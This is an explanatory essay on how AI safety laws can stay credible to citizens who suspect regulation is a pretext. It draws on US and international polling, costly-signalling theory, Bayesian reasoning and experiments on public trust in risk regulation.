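# Designing AI safety rules that stay credible to citizens who distrust regulators

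## Why do some citizens think AI safety rules are a pretext?

AI safety rules are laws and regulations that aim to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, such as a system that helps someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's network. The European Union adopted a general law on AI in 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Support for regulating AI is high in every country where the surveys below measured it. Yet many people who want rules doubt the governments that would write and enforce them, and some think safety is a pretext.

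A pretext is a stated reason for a rule that hides the real one. If a city closes a bar over fire-code violations because the mayor dislikes the owner, the violations are a pretext even if they are real. Likewise, showing that AI is dangerous does not settle whether the danger is the real reason for a rule. Regulatory capture is a related problem in which regulation is bent to serve the industry it should control. Unlike a pretext, which is present from the first draft of a rule, capture can develop years after an honest start, once a regulator depends on the companies for information and staff.

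Outsiders have trouble proving whether a safety rule is a pretext. Yew and Judge (2025) point out in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, a study of how companies use protective technology to influence the law, that the answer can depend on what the people arguing for a measure intended. They also describe a milder practice called framing, in which a company stresses how a measure protects people and stays quiet about how it saves the company money. Both effects can be real. Citizens can't see intentions, but they can see a rule's text, who backed it and who gains from it. For citizens who distrust regulators, a rule is credible if they have grounds to believe its stated purpose without trusting the people who made it.

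Some citizens doubt a regulator's competence, while others doubt its motives, and one person can doubt both. People who doubt its competence expect officials to try to make AI safe and fail, perhaps because companies hire away the good engineers. Those who doubt its motives expect officials to pursue some goal other than safety and achieve it. A bigger budget and better engineers therefore reassure the first group but alarm the second.

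Distrust is different from a lack of trust. Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and Mayer (2024), in *How Distrust is Driving Artificial Intelligence Regulation in the European Union*, define distrust as a confident expectation that things will go badly, and note that it is possible to neither trust nor distrust someone. They mainly argue that distrust of technology pushed AI onto the EU's political agenda. Together with the polls below, this helps explain why many people who want rules because they distrust AI are also wary of those rules because they distrust the state.

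### Four suspicions

The most familiar charge is that a safety rule protects large companies from smaller rivals and from open models, which anyone can download and run. A large company can absorb compliance costs that a start-up may not be able to, and the developer of an open model cannot supervise or recall copies that strangers have already downloaded. In November 2025 Anthropic, a frontier developer, reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its models for a cyberattack with little human involvement. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, which had released open models of its own, accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies so that open source models are regulated out of existence", as quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. LeCun was also reacting to a call for tougher regulation that a US senator, Chris Murphy, had made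 after the report, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. A month earlier, on 14 October, the White House AI adviser David Sacks had posted that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as reported in Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Neither man produced evidence of intent in these remarks. Anthropic had warned of a danger and might profit from the response, which is equally consistent with a pretext and a sincere warning.

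A second worry is that safety rules will be used to control speech. Vice President JD Vance raised it at the AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, where he promised that American AI would not become a tool of "authoritarian censorship". He accepted rules that keep predators away from children online, but objected to rules that stop adults from reading opinions that a government classes as misinformation. He also complained about the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. On this view, safety is the stated reason for such rules and control over opinion is the real one. Five months later, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of ideological neutrality. An opponent of his administration could likewise suspect that the order's real purpose is to control opinion.

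Another reason is fear of surveillance. To enforce a rule on AI, officials need to know who is training what, on which chips and for whom, and the same records could be used to watch people. In May 2025 members of Congress proposed requiring advanced chips for export to include a way to verify their location, to catch smuggling. On 5 August 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded to the wider push for built-in controls with a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since it wants to sell chips abroad. Even so, many people would be receptive to the worry. In a February 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 71% of US adults expected the increased use of AI to make their personal information less secure. That finding is about the technology rather than its regulators, but people who already fear for their data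 are unlikely to welcome officials keeping more records.

The last suspicion is the opposite, that the rule is a weak measure meant to prevent a strong one. Yew and Judge made a version of this argument in November 2025. They wrote that companies develop their own safety tests and commitments, describe the science as rigorous but young, and so steer lawmakers towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. They quote Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed, in which the company said that the immaturity of AI testing "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". In their view, a test can be useful and still prevent a binding law. In 2026, according to The Next Web, safety advocates made a similar charge against Anthropic, calling a federal bill it had drafted weaker than the main one before Congress.

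Critics accuse the same company of wanting rules strict enough to crush its rivals and rules too weak to bind it. Both accusations could be true of different rules, or even of different clauses in one rule. People who suspect favours to big companies, censorship or surveillance fear that a safety rule gives someone too much power, while people who suspect a decoy fear that it gives the regulator too little. A legislator who cuts a rule back therefore reassures the first group but confirms the second group's suspicion.

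A dispute in June 2026 shows how the fear of too much power arises in practice. The US government had stopped Anthropic from distributing its most advanced models. TechCentral.ie reported LeCun's view that the ban was a tool of power, and quoted him as saying, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." He objected to the ban even though he had accused Anthropic of wanting restrictions on others. Security experts signed a letter defending the model, and according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) they argued that competing models, some of them Chinese, could reproduce the disputed capability. Comparing the reason for a rule with what the rule covers is a good test for a pretext, but a mismatch doesn't prove bad faith, because officials also act in haste or on poor information. Another letter, *Open platforms beat power plays*, published by the education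 company DeepLearning.AI, objected to the power that both the government and Anthropic had shown over access to AI. For its author, the problem was that anyone had the power to switch the models off.

### What the polls measured

Politicians, executives and academics made all of these statements. It is harder to tell how many ordinary citizens agree, because the large surveys have mostly measured trust in general.

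Pew surveyed 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026 and asked how much confidence they had in the government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively". *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67% answered "not too much" or "none", up from 62% in August 2024. The increase was entirely in "none", which rose from 21% to 26%, while "not too much" stayed at 41%.

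The party figures moved much more than the total. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* gives the breakdown, which counts independents with the party they lean towards:

| Little or no confidence in... | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
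| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Between the two surveys, a Republican president replaced a Democratic one. Distrust fell by 9 points among Republicans and rose by 20 among Democrats, making Democrats the more distrustful party. Much of this distrust seems to depend on who holds office. A law will probably outlast the administration that signs it, so the citizens who trusted its first enforcers may distrust the next ones.

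Pew asked about effective regulation, so a Democrat who answers "none" may think the administration is incompetent, beholden to the industry, or likely to use the rules against its enemies, and the answer doesn't show which. The wording also affects how many people express trust. In March 2025 Pew asked 3,605 adults whether they trusted "the U.S.", with no mention of its government, to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that 44% trusted it a lot or some and 47% had little or no trust. In the 2026 survey, the trusting share is only 25%, even if "some" confidence counts as trust. Part of the gap may come from the 2025 answer scale, which had fewer steps. People may also think better of their country than of its government, or the new administration may have lost goodwill over its first year; the two surveys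 don't show which. Democrats were already the more distrustful party in March 2025, with 56% distrustful compared with 38% of Republicans. They were also more willing to trust the European Union on AI (54%) than the United States (36%).

Low confidence has not reduced the demand for rules. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked whether government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 65% said too little and 8% too much in a survey that ran from 17 February to 20 March 2026. In June and July, 68% said too little, a change within the margin of error. Most Republicans (53%, then 58%) and most Democrats (77%, then 80%) gave that answer. The number depends on the question here too. In a poll of 2,585 registered voters in early June, which Columbia Gorge News reported, only 45%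 said "too little" and 13% "too much". About a fifth of its respondents chose none of the three answers, compared with 1% in Annenberg's survey. Among those who did choose one, about 56% said "too little".

Roughly a third of American adults, at the very least, want more AI regulation from a government that they do not expect to do it well. Nobody asked the same people both questions, but we can calculate the minimum overlap. If 67% of the public lack confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI and 65% think it regulates too little, the two shares add up to 132%, so at least 32% must hold both views. The same calculation gives minimums of 51% for Democrats and 14% for Republicans. These figures are rough because they combine two samples, and Annenberg interviewed only citizens.

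Americans have relatively little trust in their country to regulate AI by international standards. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that a median of 55% of adults across 25 other countries trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, while 32% did not. Trust ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. The survey covered 28,333 people between January and April 2025 (Axios, *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety*, 2025). In most of the countries, as in the United States, supporters of the governing party trusted the state more than other people did. In 19 of them, people who were more excited than concerned about AI also trusted their country more to regulate it. Citizens who are more worried about AI, and so have more reason to want safety rules, therefore tend to have less trust in the government that would write them.

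Evidence is mixed on whether a foreign or international regulator would overcome citizens' distrust of their own. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports that a median of 53% trust the EU to regulate AI, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. People trust the EU about as much as their own countries.

### An experiment in seven countries

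Trust polls can't show how distrust affects people's views of a rule, but Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, come closer. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They first asked how far people agreed that "AI requires regulation", on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.3 overall and 5.4 in the United States.

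Respondents then took part in a conjoint experiment, in which the features of proposals vary at random so that researchers can measure the effect of each one. Every respondent saw nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in war, and picked one from each pair. The proposals differed in their aim (people's safety or technological innovation), in who developed them (government authorities or technology firms) and in their level (national or international). Aiming for safety rather than innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by about 12.5 percentage points. Being developed by government authorities and being international each added about 3 points.

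Trust in government did not predict support for regulating AI. Respondents with high trust scored 0.12 points above those with low trust on the seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who saw AI as a high risk scored 0.63 points above those who saw it as a low one. Lundgren and Tallberg had not registered this analysis in advance and call it exploratory, so it deserves some caution, though a sample this large would probably have revealed a strong effect. If American opinion follows the same pattern, wanting regulation and trusting the regulator are close to independent, and the overlap between the Pew and Annenberg answers would be nearer 44% (0.65 × 0.67) than the minimum of 32%.

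Respondents with more confidence in their national government did, however, prefer government authority to company authority more strongly than those with less, though this result is also exploratory. Together, the two findings suggest that distrustful citizens still want AI regulated and care a good deal about who regulates it. Respondents with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job favoured government authority considerably more than people with none of these. This should worry lawmakers, because the people who draft rules are likely to be more comfortable with official power than the people they need to convince.

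The large effect of the word "safety" reflects a real public wish, but it also gives people with other aims a reason to use safety as a pretext, since the label gains them 12 points. The experiment gave respondents no reason to doubt the label, because it included no information about who might profit from a proposal. It also did not vary expiry dates, audits or any other feature that might let a sceptic check the stated purpose.

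### The rules in dispute

Five rules illustrate these suspicions. *New York RAISE Act*, from the payments news site The Paypers (2026), and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describe the state laws.

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days.
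- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires published safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours.
- Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, from 2028.
- The EU AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets duties for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models.
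- The FRONTIER Act is a proposed US federal law on frontier AI.

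## When does a feature of a rule show good faith?

A feature of a rule gives a sceptic evidence of good faith if sincere rule-makers would accept it and those using safety as a pretext would avoid it. Such a feature is a costly signal, meaning that it burdens someone with a hidden motive more than a sincere person. Calling a rule a safety measure gives no such evidence, because a legislator who wants to protect a large company can do it as easily as one who fears an accident.

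### Costly signals

The economist Michael Spence worked out the idea for employers, who can't see how productive applicants are before hiring them. In an example from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and another is worth 2. Education doesn't change what either group produces, but each unit costs the less productive workers 1, in effort as well as money, and the more productive workers only ½. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers skip education if 1 > 2 − y*, and more productive workers get y* units if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2, so the employer can tell the groups apart by their education. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer couldn't tell them apart.

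Citizens who distrust regulators are in a similar position to the employer, because they can't see motives. Let Gₛ be what a sincere rule-maker gains from a rule, compared with having no rule, and let cₛ be what a particular feature takes away from that gain. Let Gₚ and cₚ be the same quantities for a pretextual rule-maker. The feature separates the two if

Gₛ − cₛ > 0 > Gₚ − cₚ

In words, the sincere rule-maker still gains from the rule after bearing the feature's cost, and the pretextual one does not.

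Suppose a law would make developers report large training runs to an agency. A sincere minister values the reports at 10 for safety and 1 for other government work. A minister who wants to watch people values them at 1 for safety and 10 for surveillance. Each minister counts the effort of passing the law as a loss of 3, so both gain 8. Now add a purpose limitation, a legal bar on using the reports for anything but safety. The sincere minister's gain falls by 1, to 7. The other minister's falls by 10, to a loss of 2, so that minister drops the bill. But if officials expect to get away with half of the forbidden uses, the bar takes only 5 from the second minister, who still gains 3. Both ministers can then include the bar, so including it doesn't show good faith.

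The condition also assumes that a minister loses something by leaving the feature out. If a bill would pass just as easily without the bar, a minister who wants surveillance will leave the bar out, and a sincere minister may not bother to add it.

Proving sincerity can be wasteful. In Spence's example, raising the education requirement y* above the minimum needed to distinguish productive workers from less productive ones hurts the productive workers and helps nobody. If the two groups are equally large, everyone would be better off with no signalling. A legislature that puts many restraints on a safety agency to prove its good faith could likewise leave citizens less safe. The best feature is therefore the least burdensome one that a rule-maker using safety as a pretext would still refuse.

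The comparison with hiring is imperfect because citizens may never find out whether a rule was a pretext. Spence's employer eventually finds out how productive each worker is and corrects any mistaken beliefs about education, but citizens can go on misreading a feature of a rule for years.

### How much should a feature change a sceptic's mind?

By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, a feature of a rule is evidence of good faith to the extent that sincere rule-makers are more likely than pretextual ones to include it. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a citizen thinks a rule is 60% likely to be a pretext. Of 100 such rules, 60 would be pretexts and 40 would be sincere. If 80% of sincere rule-makers and 60% of pretextual ones would include a feature such as a promise to consult the public, then 32 sincere rules and 36 pretexts would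 have it. A citizen who sees the feature should therefore think the rule is about 53% likely (36/68) to be a pretext, only slightly less than before.

Now suppose that 70% of sincere rule-makers and only 10% of pretextual ones would include a different feature. It appears in 28 sincere rules and 6 pretexts, so the chance of a pretext falls to 6/34, or about 18%. The general formula, where p is the citizen's starting belief that the rule is a pretext, is

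P(pretext | feature) = p × P(feature | pretext) ÷ [p × P(feature | pretext) + (1 − p) × P(feature | sincere)]

The absence of a feature is evidence too:

| Share of sincere / pretextual rule-makers who include the feature | Chance of a pretext if the feature is present | Chance if it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 60% | 53% | 75% |
| 70% / 10% | 18% | 82% |

Citizens are most alarmed when a rule lacks the feature that would reassure them most, so they also distrust the 30% of sincere rule-makers who leave it out.

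Several weak features can add up, but slowly. Seven features like the promise to consult would reassure this citizen as much as the single strong one, but only if they were independent of each other. They probably wouldn't be, since a rule-maker who adds one easy reassurance to look sincere will add more. The citizen's starting belief also matters. Someone who is 95% sure that the rule is a pretext would still think it 73% likely after seeing the strong feature, and no feature would change the mind of someone who is certain.

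Nobody can count sincere and pretextual laws, so a citizen has to estimate these percentages from rule-makers' incentives. Once pretextual rule-makers learn that a feature reassures people, they copy it unless the drawbacks deter them. As the share of pretextual laws with the feature rises from 10% towards the 70% found among sincere laws, the feature gradually stops being evidence of good faith.

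### Limiting officials and revealing motives

A feature can reassure people by restricting what officials can do later, or by revealing something about the motives of the people who proposed it. Underhill and Ayres (2022) call these the disciplining effect and the signalling effect in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, an experiment on clauses that end a law on a set date. They note that the signal can be ambiguous. An expiry date may suggest that sponsors are acting in good faith and will let the law change if it fails. It may also suggest that reluctant supporters expect the law to fail, or that the sponsors knew it was bad enough to need a concession.

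Evidence of motive and restrictions on officials can occur separately. If opponents force a purpose limitation into a bill, it binds the sponsors but reveals little about them. For a citizen who fears surveillance, an effective limit may be enough, whatever the sponsors wanted. A legislator who sells shares in AI companies before proposing a bill gives evidence of motive without restricting any official.

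Political scientists make a similar distinction when they study how governments convince each other that they mean what they say. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, separates sinking costs from tying hands. Leaders sink costs when they pay up front, for example by mobilising troops. They tie their hands when they arrange to suffer later if they break their word, for example by making a public commitment that voters would punish them for abandoning. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two more types by asking when the cost falls and whether it depends on later conduct. The AI examples in this table are illustrations, not Quek's:

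| Type of signal | When the cost falls | Does later conduct affect it? | Possible example in an AI rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | At the start | No | A sponsor sells shares in AI companies |
| Reducible cost | At the start | Yes, good conduct recovers it | An agency gives up part of its budget until a reviewer confirms that it kept to the stated purpose |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | A government signs a binding contract for yearly outside reviews |
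| Tied hands | Later | Yes, only a breach triggers it | Anyone harmed can sue if officials use safety data for something else |

In Quek's experiments, low costs did not make sunk, instalment or tied-hands signals more credible, but high costs made them much more credible. Only reducible costs improved credibility even when they were low. The theory concerns threats and promises between states, so the pattern may not carry over to legislation. If it does, a token restraint would often be no more credible than a promise. Quek also notes that some instalment costs are believable only when the signaller's hands are tied. For example, a government that announces ten years of funding for reviews without signing a contract can cut the funding in the second year.

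Real acts often sink costs and tie hands at the same time. Slantchev, a political scientist who studies military coercion, argues that military moves do both. A sponsor who spends political capital to pass a law that lets citizens sue the government also does both.

Sincere people also give something up when they tie their hands. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the idea of tying hands to the economist Thomas Schelling and responds that leaders tend to avoid it because they want to stay flexible. AI regulators have good reason to want flexibility, since a restriction that fits this year's models may be obsolete next year. In the condition above, a rigid feature raises cₛ as well as cₚ, and a rigid enough one would drive away sincere people.

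### Commitment through independent agencies

Legislatures have particular trouble committing to a policy, because the next legislature can repeal what they enact. One solution is to give power to a body that politicians do not control. Majone (1996), in *Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility*, argues that democracies need such bodies, which he calls non-majoritarian institutions, because a policy that suits a government when it makes a promise may not suit it later, and everyone knows this in advance.

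A telephone company can't move its buried cables to another country, so a government can promise fair prices to attract the investment, then lower those prices once the network is built. *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (Levy and Spiller, 1994) compared privatised telecoms companies in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom, and found that very different regulatory procedures could work well as long as something restrained arbitrary action by officials. In later work, Levy and Spiller named three restraints that have to operate together: limits on the regulator's discretion, limits on changing the regulatory system, and institutions that enforce both.

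Independent agencies were rare in Europe in the early 1980s and common by the end of the century. Gilardi (2005), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism*, attributes part of this growth to governments that wanted to make credible commitments while privatising utilities, and part to governments that feared their successors would undo their policies.

This research is about convincing investors, who have money at stake and lawyers to read the statute, so it applies only partly to citizens. Both groups fear that officials will use their power arbitrarily, and many Americans' confidence in the government on AI seems to depend on which party holds office, so an agency's independence from politicians might reassure citizens too. But it could worry a citizen who fears regulatory capture, because an agency that ministers can't direct may still be close to the companies. Majone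 (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, accepts that delegation creates problems of democratic legitimacy, and proposes making agencies more accountable rather than less independent.

### Trustworthiness that people can check

Increasing trust may be the wrong purpose for these features. In her TEDx talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill calls more trust "a stupid aim", citing people who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with their savings. She wants people to trust only the trustworthy, which means judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in a particular matter. If someone asked whether you trust fishmongers, she says, you would probably answer, "To do what?" Polls about trust in general are therefore a poor guide to whether people are trusting the trustworthy.

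Her example of good evidence is a shop that lets her return socks without questions. She trusts it because it has made itself vulnerable to her. The refund also meets Spence's condition, since it costs a shop with good socks little and a shop with bad ones a lot. The offer is good evidence because the customer can judge the socks and claim the money herself. If she first had to persuade the shop's complaints department, the offer would be much weaker evidence.

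People rarely have simple ways to judge institutions, and untrustworthy institutions hide what they are. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill therefore wants systems of accountability to give institutions a reason to behave well and to give the public evidence that non-experts can use. Many don't provide that evidence. Her example is the medical consent form, which protects the hospital from lawsuits but is often too hard for patients to understand. Safety reports under an AI law could also be too hard for the public to understand if companies write them for the regulator's lawyers.

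O'Neill supports her case with polls that showed trust falling during the decades when accountability grew. This is weak evidence, because the two trends could have separate causes. In her TEDx talk, she also says that polls over 20 years show little sign of a decline. But her point about usable evidence doesn't depend on whether trust fell.

Publishing everything would not solve the problem either. O'Neill argues in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, that a flood of unsorted information can produce confusion rather than trust. People trust wisely when they can trace a claim to its source and check it. Institutions should therefore answer to people with "sufficient time and experience to assess the evidence".

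Few citizens have that time, and few will ever read an AI law. These features can still matter to them, because they can rely on people they trust who do read it. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed California voters who faced five complicated ballot measures on insurance reform. Poorly informed voters who had a simple cue could vote much like well-informed voters. Lupia and Mathew McCubbins later argued, in remarks published by Newswise (1998), that a reasoned choice requires the ability to predict consequences, not full information, and that people use advice to fill gaps in their knowledge. Someone who fears surveillance might follow a civil liberties group, for example, while someone worried about the future of open models might follow an engineer who builds them.

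Sceptics who take advice must still trust their advisers, as O'Neill notes, but they can choose advisers who had no part in making the rule. Expert checking may also reduce the need for costly signals. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2020) extends Spence's model to include some employers who can partly judge workers directly. Some productive workers then skip the signal and find jobs with these better-informed employers. Similarly, if a sceptical group's lawyers can see that a power is narrow, a sincere legislature may not need to add a painful restraint to prove its good faith.

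An adviser's verdict is useful only if the adviser could have reached a different one. When a group that condemns every AI bill condemns another, its followers learn nothing about that bill. An endorsement from a group that often refuses to give one is much stronger evidence. Some groups also raise money by alarming their supporters and may never find a rule acceptable.

### Four tests for a feature

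These arguments suggest four questions to ask about any feature of a rule. The questions concern motives rather than competence, so an honest agency that can't hire engineers could satisfy all four.

1. Would it cost a pretextual rule-maker more than a sincere one? The answer depends on which hidden purpose the sceptic has in mind. A bar on sharing data is costly for someone who wants surveillance and almost free for someone who wants to protect a large company from its rivals. The cost also has to be large enough to outweigh the hidden gain.

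2. Can outsiders see it? A confidential limit on an agency's powers may restrain its officials, but citizens can't update their beliefs on something they don't know about. The same is true of a feature that exists on paper if nobody outside can see whether officials apply it.

3. Can the sceptics' own experts check it? Seeing that a company passed a test is different from being able to examine the test. Experts whom the government picked don't meet this standard if the sceptics suspect the government. The sceptics' chosen experts need access to the evidence, enough time to study it and the freedom to publish a negative verdict.

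4. Is it hard to undo quietly? Legislatures can and sometimes should amend their laws, especially on a technology that changes this fast, so a feature doesn't have to be permanent. But if removing it takes a public vote, the people who remove it have to defend the change and sceptics get a warning. If an agency can remove it with an unannounced change to its guidance, a pretextual rule-maker can include it at no cost and drop it once people stop paying attention.

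## Does the design of a rule change the minds of people who distrust its makers?

A feature of a rule can be good evidence that its makers are acting in good faith and still fail to persuade sceptics. They may not notice it, may not believe it, or may care more about whether they like the result. Psychologists and political scientists have tested how people react in experiments, mostly about nuclear power, carbon storage, pesticides and climate policy. Design often changed what people thought of a procedure, but researchers disagree about whether it also makes people accept a decision they dislike.

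### Losing trust and regaining it

Slovic (1998), in *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992*, describes a survey in which respondents rated how far each of 45 invented news events, considered alone, would raise or lower their trust in the managers of a fictitious nuclear power plant. Bad news lowered trust much more than good news raised it. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that disputes over risk are a side effect of participatory democracy, not a result of public ignorance or irrationality, and that technological and social changes that steadily destroy trust make them worse.

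Part of the gap may arise because an accident is a bigger event than a year without one. Zhu, Yao and Jiang (2023), in *Vulnerability or resilience?*, review later studies and conclude that the gap appears only under some conditions. They also tested whether it matters if people experience bad treatment or only hear about it. In their first study, 138 Chinese students could take a safe 10 yuan or gamble on a partner (actually a computer program), who would leave them either 15 yuan (a fair split) or 8 (a selfish one). A selfish split made students less willing to gamble by 1.32 points on a nine-point scale, while a fair one made them more willing by only 0.40 points. That difference was at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.050). There was no significant gap when a lottery decided the split. In their second study, 148 students received descriptions instead of experiences,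 and good and bad news had effects of similar size.

Most citizens will only ever read about an AI regulator, so good news may help it more than Slovic's finding suggests, but sceptics are harder to persuade. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, in which people's reactions to news depended on how much they already trusted the industry as well as on whether the news was good or bad. *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology* cites similar evidence on genetically modified food, and explains that people give more weight to information that fits what they already believe. A citizen who expects officials to abuse a rule will therefore tend to discount the clause that forbids the abuse and remember the news story about a breach.

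According to an analysis in the University of Antwerp's research news, public investigation, real reform and greater openness can together repair trust in regulation, even after a catastrophic failure. But the analysis covers regulators that failed at their job, and people who think a regulator lied about what its job was may be harder to win back.

### Trust in motives and confidence in performance

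The psychologists Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist separate trust from confidence. In their usage, people trust someone when they accept being vulnerable to them because they approve of their intentions and values. Confidence is the belief, based on experience or evidence, that something will happen as expected. You can have confidence in a car's brakes, but you can trust only a person or something like a person, such as an organisation. A citizen can be confident that an agency will inspect every data centre on schedule and still distrust its reasons for inspecting them.

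Terwel (2009), in *Origins and consequences of public trust*, used a similar division between competence and integrity in experiments on carbon capture and storage, which collects carbon dioxide from power plants and buries it, for example in empty gas fields. He started from a psychological finding that people give more weight to good news when judging competence and to bad news when judging integrity. If so, Slovic's asymmetry applies mainly to suspicions about motives.

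In one experiment, Terwel presented an organisation as either competent or incompetent, and as either for or against carbon storage. Participants' views followed the organisation's position only if it seemed competent. A second experiment varied the organisation's integrity instead. If it seemed to lack integrity, participants thought worse of carbon storage when the organisation supported it than when the organisation opposed it. If it seemed honest, its position made no reliable difference. A lawmaker can therefore expect an AI rule to lose support if it gains a backer who seems dishonest to citizens.

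People who deal with regulators professionally seem to judge them mainly on performance. *What drives trust in regulatory agencies*, an experiment with 752 decision-makers in six countries, reports that their trust in an agency depended on how well it performed and not on whether it was national or European. Ordinary citizens can rarely see an agency's performance as closely as decision-makers in the organisations it affects, and a good record wouldn't be enough to earn the trust of those who think the agency is pursuing the wrong goal.

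### Claiming only noble motives

Terwel and three colleagues at Leiden University studied what happens when an organisation explains why it supports something. They first surveyed 264 Dutch citizens online, asking each about one real organisation involved in carbon storage, either an environmental group or an industrial company. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was 5.02 for the environmental groups and 4.27 for the companies. Respondents rated both about equally competent (4.67 and 4.65), but thought the environmental groups acted mainly for the public and the companies mainly for themselves. Once the researchers accounted for these perceived motives, the difference in trust disappeared. Because the survey was correlational and its respondents had volunteered through advertisements, the team then ran experiments.

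In the first study, 78 students read part of a report in favour of carbon storage. Half believed that environmental groups had written it and half that industrial companies had. The report argued that the technology would either reduce acidification or help Dutch exports grow. In a pilot study, other students had rated the two arguments about equally credible. Students trusted the authors more when the argument matched the motive they already attributed to them (4.12) than when it didn't (3.55), though this difference narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.052). The match also made the authors seem more honest, which accounted for the difference in trust.

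The second experiment, with 51 students, gave a clearer result. Each student read a report by industrial companies with two environmental arguments, two economic arguments, or one of each.

| Arguments the companies gave | Trust (1 to 7) | Perceived honesty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Two environmental | 2.84 | 2.92 |
| Two economic | 3.84 | 4.29 |
| One of each | 4.10 | 4.00 |

People trusted the companies about equally when they gave only economic arguments and when they mixed these with environmental ones, and much less when they mentioned only the environment. The companies could therefore claim a public benefit without losing trust if they also admitted their own interest. Even then, trust only reached the middle of the scale.

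A legislator who says that an AI bill exists purely to protect the public is in much the same position as the companies that talked only about the environment, at least with listeners who already suspect another motive. So is an AI developer that supports a safety law without mentioning what it stands to gain. Both would probably do better to state the other interest openly. A sponsor could say that the bill will also spare local companies from a patchwork of rules, or that she wants something to show voters. The admission has to address the motive that listeners suspect, however, because someone who fears surveillance will learn nothing useful from a senator who admits to wanting votes.

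Terwel applies the idea to the Brent Spar, an oil storage structure that Shell planned to sink in the deep sea in 1995. Shell said the environmental risk was negligible, Greenpeace said Shell was choosing the cheap option, and public opposition forced the company to give up the plan. Terwel thinks the public would have been more accepting if Shell had admitted its financial interest. This can't be tested, and Greenpeace might have used the admission against the company.

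Candour of this kind is also weak evidence of trustworthiness, because a rule-maker with a bad hidden motive can easily confess to a harmless one. It can raise people's trust without giving them better reason to trust.

### Which procedures people prefer

If what regulators say has limited effect, the design of the rule may do more. The most detailed evidence concerns pesticides. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, as a probable human carcinogen. The European Commission renewed its approval in 2017 for a shortened period of five years, and more than a million people signed a petition for a ban.

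For *Governance Reforms and Public Acceptance of Regulatory Decisions*, Zeitlin, van der Duin and colleagues surveyed 9,022 people in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden in June 2020. In a conjoint experiment, each respondent compared three pairs of procedures for approving a new pesticide and rated all six. The table shows how much each feature of a procedure changed the share of people who supported it.

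| Feature | Compared with | Change in support (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after approval, with power to withdraw the product | No systematic monitoring | +22.1 |
| Officials consider all relevant scientific studies | Only the manufacturer's studies | +15.2 |
| Officials consider only studies by an independent public body | Only the manufacturer's studies | +15.1 |
| Officials consider effects on small and organic farmers | No such extra factors | +7.7 |
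| EU and national authorities decide together | National authorities alone | +6.1 |
| The EU decides alone | National authorities alone | −0.5 (not significant) |
| Food prices rise by 3% | No rise | −7.7 |

Respondents cared more about how officials would decide than about which level of government they worked for. The most popular combination had 72.3% support, or 64.7% if it raised food prices by 3%. Results varied little between the six countries.

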